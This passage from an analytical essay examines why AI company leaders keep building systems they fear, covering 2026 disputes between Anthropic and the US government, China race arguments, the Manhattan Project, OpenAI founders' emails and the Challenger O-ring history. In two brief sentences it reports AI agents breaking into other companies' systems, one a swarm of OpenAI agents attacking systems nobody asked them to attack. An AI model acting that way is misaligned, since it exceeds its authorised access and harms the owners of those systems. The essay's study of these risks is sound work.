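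Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February, before he had punished anyone, that the other companies had raised no such concerns, so it would be wrong to attribute their compliance to fear of punishment. Some employees disagreed with their companies, and staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic also survived. Its revenue grew rapidly through the dispute, investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares in November, and parts of the government kept seeking access to Mythos. An executive could conclude that a company can refuse and survive if officials badly want its model, but not if the model is easy to replace.

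Amodei's refusal is some of the better evidence about his motives, because he held to it after Hegseth had named the penalty. But the two limits concerned how the military could use Claude, and keeping them did not require Anthropic to build more slowly or fall behind its competitors. He may also have expected to lose his staff's trust if he gave in.

### When the government held back models

In June 2026, the government's focus shifted from contracts to the release of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let officials test new models before their public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking all AI companies to give the government early access voluntarily. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that industry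 had lobbied for a lighter version and that the order cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls, which normally restrict what technology a company may supply to foreigners. It let them return on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a public order. In October, Lawfare, an American site about law and national security, described these events as a de facto licensing system, although the executive order states that it is not intended to require licences.

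Executives probably learned more about timing than about money from the June order. A chief executive who spends months preparing a release now has to consider that officials could stop it almost at once, and that they may be prepared to back a polite request with an order. OpenAI complied by limiting GPT-5.6, but its leaders could have done so because they had learned this lesson or because they agreed with officials that the model needed care.

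The withdrawal also showed that a frontier AI company can take its best models off the market for 19 days and recover, although leaders often describe a pause as commercially impossible. This pause was short, but it was also the most expensive kind, because Anthropic paused alone and its rivals were free to win over its customers.

In August the leading companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework for reviewing models. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, including the models it covers and its thresholds. Secret thresholds give companies a reason to stay on good terms with officials, because a company can't easily show that officials have treated it worse than its rivals. In his leaked February memo, Amodei had written that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for failing to support Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for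 keeping its limits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. They gave it before the dispute, so it was not a response to Anthropic's punishment, and no public evidence shows that it led to better treatment for OpenAI.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page safety agreement, at the White House with the president, who had called his company "radical left". OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia also signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards.

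According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as intended, and to try to keep their models from hacking into other systems. The hacking promise addressed a real problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. He said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but didn't say who would sit on it.

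Refusing to sign would have been awkward for any of the companies, and signing committed them to little. The accord does not require them to slow down, and Trump used the same occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centres. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord contains no promise to wait and no penalty for breaking its terms, so it does little to end a prisoner's dilemma. Its auditors could still help if they get enough access to detect when a company is neglecting safety.

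Together with the events of February and June, the accord gave executives odd incentives. The government punished a company for keeping limits on its product, then stopped the same company from selling its newest models, and then asked it to help police itself while pressing ahead. In each case, officials wanted the final say. A leader who wanted to avoid trouble would learn to go along with whatever the administration currently wanted, which might make the company more careful one month and less careful the next.

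### China as a reason to keep going

Leaders have cited foreign competition to support quite different decisions. In February 2025, when Google dropped its public commitment not to build AI for weapons, Hassabis co-wrote a post arguing that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. The following month, OpenAI told the White House that America could lose the race to China unless its companies were free to train models on copyrighted material. In both cases the argument supported what the company wanted to do anyway, which is a reason to examine it closely but doesn't make it wrong.

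Amodei has made the case in more detail. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026, he argued that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought a modest slowdown was possible if the United States and its allies denied China advanced chips, because this would give them a lead, and they could use some of it to build AI more carefully. The size of the lead therefore limits how far companies can slow. If the American companies are six months ahead, their delays can total up to six months before China catches up.

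The full argument for continuing to race needs five premises:

1. The country that leads in advanced AI will gain a large and lasting advantage over the others.
2. It would be much worse for China's government to have that advantage than for the United States to have it.
3. China would keep going at much the same speed if American companies slowed down.
4. Racing adds less danger than it removes by keeping China from winning.
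5. No agreement that binds both countries is available in time.

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute several of these premises in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They doubt that winning would let a country completely dominate the losers. China, for example, could use its nuclear weapons to deter an attack even by a country with much better AI. They also argue that racing makes nuclear conflict more likely, because a government that expects a rival to gain permanent supremacy has a reason to sabotage or attack it first. The first premise therefore makes both the value of winning and the danger of racing look greater.

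Amodei's comparison of governments has an obvious basis in China's censorship and surveillance of its own citizens. But he does not assume that the American government would use powerful AI well. He refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and in the same January essay he called for hard limits on AI abuses within democracies. His case for an American lead therefore depends on limits on the American state, which are harder to take for granted after the dispute with Hegseth.

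Whether China would keep its pace if American companies slowed down is partly an empirical question. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money, which supports Amodei's view that export controls can lengthen the lead. But Chinese companies also learn from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic itself accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If following is easier than leading, an American slowdown would slow China too, and American companies could lose less of their lead than Amodei's simple subtraction suggests.

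An example with invented figures shows what the fourth premise depends on. Suppose an American leader values a safe American win at 1, a safe Chinese win at −1 and a catastrophe at −9. If American companies race, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, and the United States has a 90 percent chance of finishing first if there is no catastrophe. If they slow down, the risk falls to 15 percent, but the chance of finishing first falls to 70 percent. Slowing is then slightly better, with an expected value of −1.01 compared with −1.16 for racing. Racing becomes better if the delay cuts the risk by less than about 3.4 percentage points, or if the leader values a Chinese win below about −1.9. Two people who dislike the Chinese government equally can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how much a few months' delay would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

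Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose international cooperation instead, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. They think this could deliver most of the benefits of racing with much less risk. The natural reply is Amodei's remark at Davos that an enforceable agreement is very hard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is also mainly about states' interests. A chief executive can't sign a treaty with China, so he could accept all of it and still think he has to keep racing until governments act. He would then have a strong reason to press for a treaty and to support the inspections that would make one enforceable.

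Even if all five premises are true, they justify less than leaders sometimes claim. They limit how far American companies can slow down together, but they don't explain why those companies need to race each other. If the lead is six months, the argument allows a joint slowdown of several months, which is close to the reasoning behind Amodei's later calls for speed limits. A company that cites China but uses none of the lead for safety needs a further reason, and competition with other American companies would be a commercial one.

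### The Manhattan Project

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had a similar reason for hurrying. They feared that Germany would build one first. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He left Los Alamos in December 1944, after learning that the Germans had abandoned their effort. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and its scientists tested a bomb in July.

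In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled asking colleagues why they stayed after the threat that had brought them to the project was gone. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether their predictions were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared that leaving would damage their careers.

The comparison has limits. The United States was still at war with Japan after Germany's defeat, so the work still had a military purpose, and officials had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. Rotblat also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. If his memory is right, fear of Germany had motivated many of the scientists more than it motivated Groves. And China is still in the AI race, so nobody can yet observe whether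 AI leaders would slow down if it dropped out, as Germany did in 1945.

Leaders could, however, say in advance what would change their minds. A leader who races only because of China should be able to name a lead, perhaps a year or two, at which he would slow down. He should also want good information about how fast China is moving. The Allies raced for years against a German atomic bomb programme that was far behind their own, and did not learn this until late in the war.

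The bomb's designers also considered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote the 1946 report that Häggström compares with OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4. They calculated that burning nitrogen would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from nuclear reactions, so the fire could not spread. They still called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Physicists had reached the same conclusion before the 1945 test. The physicists could calculate the danger from theory, whereas AI leaders' estimates of the risk of catastrophe are personal guesses.

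Arthur Compton, who directed part of the project, wrote in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. According to an interview published in 1959, he would have stopped the work if the chance of that had been more than about three in a million. His colleague Hans Bethe disputed that account and said the calculations had ruled ignition out. Whatever the exact figure, Compton thought that even preventing a Nazi victory could not justify more than a minute risk of extinction. Amodei's 25 percent is about 80,000 times Compton's threshold, although it also covers outcomes less final than extinction.

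## The reasons leaders give, and how far they hold

Competition with China is one reason leaders give for building something they fear. They also argue that someone else would build it anyway, that they would handle it more safely than their rivals, that a careful company in the lead can raise the whole industry's standards, and that people AI could cure would die if it were delayed. Outsiders can at least partly check the premises of these arguments without knowing a leader's motives.

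### Someone else will build it

In May 2015, a few months before OpenAI's launch, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Ten years later, Musk gave a similar reason for his own work on AI and robots. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote to accompany their 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI, quotes him as saying that he had dragged his feet until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

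This replacement argument holds only if a rival is ready to build the system and would build it about as soon and as safely. The first condition is easy to believe now that several companies sell competing models. The second is more doubtful, because an extra company changes the speed and safety of the race. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, spreading the same resources over more companies brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous.

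A company can be responsible for a lot of harm even if the replacement argument is mostly correct. Suppose that AI carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and that one company's withdrawal would lower it to 19 percent because rivals would do nearly everything the company does now. The argument is then right about 95 percent of the risk, but on Jones's figures, removing that one percentage point is worth $100,000 to every American.

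People who act on the argument that a rival will build the technology anyway help make it true. Altman pointed to Google in 2015, and OpenAI's success then gave other founders a rival to point to. Häggström compares such behaviour to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. He also quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", an echo of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory. The remark leaves out the people, including Altman, who decide to pay for a technology and build it.

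### Experiments on being replaceable

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they think someone else would do the harm anyway. In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered volunteers money to let a laboratory kill a mouse. The mice were young and healthy but lacked genetic traits the laboratory needed. Volunteers saw a picture of a mouse and a video of the killing before they chose. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46 percent accepted a mouse's death for €10 or less, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*.

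Another 72 people traded in pairs. The seller had charge of a mouse, and if the two agreed on a price, both made money and the mouse died. The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reports that 72 percent were willing to trade. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 percent were willing, and the average price fell to €5.10.

In the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggested that people in large markets excuse themselves by thinking "if I don't buy or sell now, someone else will". But this excuse can't explain most of the increase in people's willingness to let a mouse die. In a pair, either person could save the mouse by refusing, and willingness still rose by 26 percentage points. Adding rivals who could step in raised it by only 4 more points. Sharing the guilt with a partner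 or concentrating on the price may have mattered more than being replaceable.

The experiment has other weaknesses. *Morals and Markets*, a critique in Libertarian Papers, objects that Falk and Szech changed several things at once between groups, and that the set-up may have nudged people towards certain answers. The journal is libertarian, so it has a reason to defend markets, but the first objection is sound. The people who decided alone also chose only once, while traders had several rounds, so some traders may have got used to the idea.

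A later experiment, reported in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), isolated the replacement argument better. Falk, Neuber and Szech put people into groups of eight who all chose at the same time. If even one person took the money, all eight mice died. A significantly larger share of people took the money in these groups than when each person decided the fate of a single mouse.

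In a group, each person can excuse agreeing on the grounds that the mice would probably die anyway. Suppose each of the other seven people has a 46 percent chance of agreeing, the rate among people who decided alone in the 2013 experiment. The eighth person's choice matters only if all seven refuse, which has a probability of 0.54 to the seventh power, or about 1.3 percent. Agreeing therefore kills about 0.11 mice on average, compared with one mouse for somebody deciding alone. But if each of the others has only a 10 percent chance of agreeing, agreeing kills nearly four mice on average. The excuse therefore holds only for someone who expects others to agree to the killing. If everyone expects this and agrees because of it, all eight mice die, even if most people would have spared a mouse when deciding alone.

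AI leaders have more influence over each other than these volunteers did. Their rivals can see at least some of what they do and respond to it, and leaders can negotiate with each other or ask for a law. A leader who treats his rivals' choices as fixed overlooks the main way his own restraint could matter.

### Safer hands

Leaders who think that AI is inevitable often add that their own company should be the one to build it. Häggström finds this belief throughout the industry's history. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim and distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that the idea behind Anthropic was that it could "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without the company.

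A new company can reduce the overall risk by joining the race only if it is more careful than its rivals, and even then it may not. Suppose one company is building a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company enters the race, with an even chance of winning and a system that carries a 10 percent risk. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 15 percent. But if the closer race makes both companies cut corners on safety, adding 6 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to 21 percent, which is higher than if the newcomer had stayed out, even though its system is still the safer one.

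The company also has to stay careful. A founder deciding whether to start it must predict how it will behave years later, when it has shareholders and hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts. Few people could predict their own behavior in that position with much confidence, let alone their successors' behavior.

### The race to the top

Amodei responds to the concern that a careful company adds another racer by arguing that it also improves its rivals. He calls this the race to the top, and distinguishes it from hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports can help the public oversee the industry. If good practices attract researchers, rivals have to match those practices to hire.

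His main example is recruits who tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says he has seen this work repeatedly over thousands of candidates, but he doesn't name a practice or a company, and a company can become "much more interested" in a practice without adopting it. The publication dates of the companies' safety frameworks are a better test. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. We would expect this order if Anthropic had prompted the others, but governments were asking companies for such policies at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the credit belongs to Anthropic.

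Competition for staff is also more likely to spread cheap safety practices than expensive ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good researcher is worth $5 million a year to a company. A safety practice that costs $50 million a year pays for itself if it attracts more than ten researchers, so rivals have a reason to copy it. A pause that cost $5 billion a year would have to attract a thousand researchers to break even. The race to the top could therefore give every company a testing team and a published policy without slowing any of them down.

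Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic could therefore keep some of its influence while following closely behind. Leading is justified only if the extra influence reduces the risk by more than the extra speed increases it. Amodei says that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, but he doesn't estimate either effect.

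Karpf objects that Amodei's policy proposals all benefit Anthropic, since he wants governments to require tests and audits that the company already carries out. This is true of some of them, but it doesn't show much about his motives. A company that adopted a test because it thought the test necessary would also want a law requiring its rivals to use it.

### The cost of delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has personal reasons to care about the timing. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about what AI can do, people whom it might have saved will die during each year of delay.

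About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in roughly 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive now, a one-year delay would therefore save lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

Someone who shares Amodei's view of the danger should find that easy to accept. If the risk of extinction is 25 percent and a two-year delay cuts it by a tenth, the delay saves an expected 200 million lives and loses 60 million. (Amodei's 25 percent includes outcomes less final than extinction, so the benefit on his view may be smaller.) But for someone who puts the whole risk at 0.2 percent, even a one-year delay that eliminated the risk would lose more lives than it was expected to save. People who disagree about whether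 to delay may value lives in the same way and disagree only about the danger.

The calculation probably overstates the harm from waiting. New drugs still need years of trials in patients, and specialised AI for biology could continue while companies slowed their most general models. But if nobody used the delay to make AI safer, it would lead to deaths without reducing the risk. Amodei thinks companies would use the time well. He proposes pacing because, he writes, an extra year or two of safety research could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". On his premises, the need for new treatments is a reason not to stop permanently, but only a weak reason not to slow down.

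Häggström raises a different objection, that AI leaders are taking a risk with other people's lives without asking them. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. AI promises far more than five minutes, so the comparison doesn't show that the gamble is wrong, but the driver does ask his passengers first. A patient with an incurable disease might accept a 10 percent risk of catastrophe for a chance of a cure, and a healthy parent might refuse, but a chief executive now decides for both. He doesn't think everyone should have a veto, since that would end most technological progress. He wants well-informed voters to choose through elections, and says that nothing like this exists.

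### Reasons that leaders don't give

Besides the replacement argument and leaders' belief that AI is safer in their hands, Häggström blames a macho "we can handle it" culture and short-term market incentives. He stresses that explaining the leaders' behaviour does not excuse it.

A private email from January 2018 supports his point about confidence. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that the organization was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. More than eight years later, Amodei was asking for a slowdown so that work on safety could keep up.

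Yudkowsky and Soares think that money and the replacement argument only partly explain what the builders do. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that people in the field have grown used to extraordinary risks, which organisations can gradually come to accept. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe is at least 10,000 times higher. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe leaders who become attached to one hopeful idea for making AI safe, and who accept the arguments about extinction without feeling that their own families might die. They say the people who took the danger most seriously never founded AI companies.

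They offer much of this as a guess, though they say they spoke to many of the leaders before the companies existed. Their evidence that leaders don't feel the danger is mainly how calmly the leaders talk about it. This is weak evidence, since surgeons also talk calmly about death. A leader who sincerely puts the risk at 10 percent, and thinks his company is lowering it, might sound just as relaxed. The comparison with bridges is harder to answer, because an engineer who thought his presence made a dangerous bridge slightly safer would still close it to traffic.

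### How people come to believe what suits them

Someone can give a reason sincerely and still believe it mainly because it is convenient. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. In an influential 1990 review, Ziva Kunda argued that people want to think of themselves as objective, so they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. But their search for that case is biased, because they remember helpful facts more readily and examine unwelcome ones more harshly.

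In one of Kunda's experiments, volunteers read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, who had nothing to fear from the claim. The effect also disappeared when the article described the danger as mild.

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein showed how quickly a stake in the outcome can produce such a bias. In experiments they reviewed in 1997, pairs of students read the same documents from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student played the injured plaintiff, who was seeking about $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' predictions were about $14,500 higher on average than the defendants'.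 The two sides also differed by about $17,700 on what would be fair.

In another version, some pairs of students learned which side they were on only after reading the documents. Of those pairs, 6 percent failed to settle, compared with 28 percent of pairs who knew their side from the start. Since the experimenters assigned the roles, the students' interests must have caused the difference. The students had no history with the case and little money at stake, so people who have spent ten years on an AI company and tied their reputations to it could well be more biased.

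It helps to ask whether a real chief executive held a belief before he stood to gain from it. Altman's fear of AI does well on this test, because he wrote before co-founding OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His replacement argument does worse, because he made it in the same email in which he asked Musk whether they should start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

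The timing of Amodei's change of mind about slowing down could also be explained by either a wish to protect his position or a response to evidence. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind in 2026, when Anthropic was ahead by Karpf's account and a coordinated slowdown would, Amodei wrote, come "without sacrificing commercial advantage". By then AI had also begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

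Babcock and Loewenstein also reported that requiring students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 percent to 4 percent. Amodei acknowledged a weakness of this kind when he admitted that leading speeds up the whole field. Leaders who never mention such weaknesses give outsiders more reason to suspect that they haven't looked for them.

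### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

OpenAI's founders left an unusually full record of their private reasoning, because Musk later sued Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of betraying a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. In 2017 the founders realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024), which published some of the founders' emails, says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. Musk's own proposal that September was somewhat milder. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly, and he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a larger board.

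On 20 September, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They wrote that he might intend to give up control and later decide to keep it. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Within two years of starting OpenAI because they thought they were safer hands than Google, the founders were unsure whether they could trust each other.

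This email is fairly good evidence that Brockman and Sutskever really worried about who would control AI. They sent it to their main donor, Musk, who replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. However, rejecting Musk's terms also left them with more control, so it served their interests as well as their principles.

They also described their own motivated reasoning. They wrote that during the negotiation they had "allowed the idea of financial return" a few years away to drive their decisions, and that they had not pushed Musk on control because they thought their shares were good enough. By their account, the prospect of money kept them from asking an important question, rather than giving them a false argument.

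Brockman was blunter in his private notes. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote in September 2017, according to Fortune (2026). He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". At the 2026 trial, he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of it to the company's nonprofit foundation (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

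Yet in the January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He may well have meant it, since someone who wants a billion dollars also has reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill him. But he made the point under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", so he was also thinking about its value to OpenAI.

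The most disputed notes are from 6 November 2017. Fortune reports that Brockman and Altman had just assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" ("b-corp" meant a public benefit corporation). OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints a longer extract and argues that he was explaining why he and Sutskever should reject Musk's terms, which they never accepted. Brockman's comment in the extract that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk helps OpenAI's case. But he also expects Musk to say, "correctly", that they had not been honest with him, which weakens it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found in January 2026 that one reading of the notes would support Musk's claim of fraud, according to ChatGPT Is Eating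 the World (2026), a site that follows AI lawsuits.

The trial did not determine which reading was right. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jurors answered only questions about the time limit and did not decide whether the accusations were true, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI had told the court that he was suing to help his own AI company, so his account of the founders' motives is no more neutral than theirs.

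These records show that the founders were thinking about money and personal power while they talked in public about benefiting humanity. They show much less about how the founders weighed catastrophic risk, because the quarrel was over who would own and run OpenAI. No lawsuit has exposed comparable notes by Amodei, Hassabis or Liang, so it would be unfair to treat Brockman as greedier than they are.

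### Convenient and true

A self-serving belief can still be true. The heavy coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment had a motive to doubt the article, but their motive didn't affect whether caffeine was dangerous. Critics have motives too. Musk competes with OpenAI, and Yudkowsky and Soares, after years of arguing that AI will kill everyone, would find it hard to conclude that Anthropic is making the world safer.

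Evidence of a motive is a reason to ignore the leader's confidence and check the premises independently. Altman had a motive in 2015 to think that nobody could stop AI, because he wanted to start a laboratory. He was probably right that someone would eventually have built powerful AI without him. In his email, he did not discuss how much sooner it would arrive if he joined, or how a second well-funded laboratory would affect the first one's caution.

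## How organisations come to accept risks they once ruled out

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who build AI have grown used to extraordinary risks. An organisation can reach that point even if none of its members would have agreed to it at the start. Researchers have described three processes that could lead to this: the normalisation of deviance, ethical fading and moral disengagement. They studied rockets, prisons and laboratory games, so their work doesn't establish whether the same processes operate in AI companies.

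### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from one of its two booster rockets through a joint that a pair of rubber O-rings should have sealed. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that gas sometimes damaged the rings.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), calls what happened in those years the normalisation of deviance. When people accept a departure from what they expected and nothing terrible follows, they come to see it as normal. They then judge the next, slightly larger departure against the last one and forget the original standard.

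*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) reports that NASA came to accept damage to its booster joints through "an incremental descent into poor judgment", in which the same sequence repeated launch after launch. Engineers had predicted no damage to the joints. When a booster came back with an eroded O-ring, they treated it as a sign of danger and looked for the cause. They usually found one that seemed peculiar to that flight, fixed it, calculated how much erosion a ring could survive, and classed the remaining risk as acceptable. Several undamaged flights then seemed to confirm their analysis, and when a ring eroded again, they had a precedent for flying.

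Financial pressure made it harder to stop flying. Congress had approved the shuttle on the promise that frequent flights would pay much of its cost, and a long halt for tests would have broken that promise. One booster manager told Vaughan that on the joints "we were just eroding O-rings." He said he spent far more time on the parachutes, because a booster sank if they failed, and that was expensive.

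Senior officials could have intervened, but they learned little about the problem. At the lowest level of NASA's launch review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packs of charts. At the top level, a subject got only two pages and ten minutes. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the shuttle because of the joints, and the manager of the booster project waived it before six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the top officials responsible for the launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Its members took the waivers to mean the manager had ignored a rule. According to Vaughan, a waiver at NASA was a signed exception that followed an extra review, so the manager had obeyed the rules while the danger grew.

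### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. The answers ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Feynman points out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that, at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

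Managers argued that the shuttle had flown with the same faults before and returned safely. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. Even if each flight had a 1 percent chance of disaster, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 percent. The earlier flights were therefore very little evidence against the engineers' estimate.

NASA officials also treated the damage to the shuttle's O-rings as evidence of safety. Gas had eroded one ring a third of the way through its radius, and in a test a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so they claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

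He found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines. NASA seemed at first to have followed the rule of America's aviation regulator, which counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in many blades, some people at NASA proposed counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, a definition under which no engine had failed.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, with the rings at 53°F, gas had leaked past two of them and left soot that the engineer Roger Boisjoly described as "jet black". On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Bob Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

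George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Larry Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, disputed the reasoning. Thiokol's staff then left the line to talk privately. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. The most senior manager present, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation.

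Contractors normally had to satisfy NASA that a launch was safe, but that night Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the Presidential Commission, adding that he did not notice the change until days later. When NASA asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he said he couldn't. A rule that demanded proof of danger would have allowed the launch even if the evidence had left a 30 percent chance that the cold would destroy the shuttle, a risk that would have stopped it under the normal rule.

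The engineers had better evidence than they realised. On the night before the launch, they compared two damaged flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. Nobody that night plotted temperature against damage for every launch. Two investigators who were not engineers did so after the disaster, and Vaughan writes that the link was conclusive. All four launches with joints at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones.

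### Mistake or misconduct

In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan says she began her research expecting to find "amoral, calculating managers". She checked the three most controversial cases in which the commission said managers had broken NASA's rules, and found that they had followed the rules in all three. She concluded that the disaster was a mistake and that "no one intended any harm". On her account, pressure to launch had already shaped what both managers and engineers thought was reasonable, without anyone deliberately trading lives for the schedule.

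The Presidential Commission judged the managers more harshly. In its chapter on the history of the joint, it wrote that as the joint problems grew worse, NASA "minimized them in management briefings and reports". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, the commission found that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

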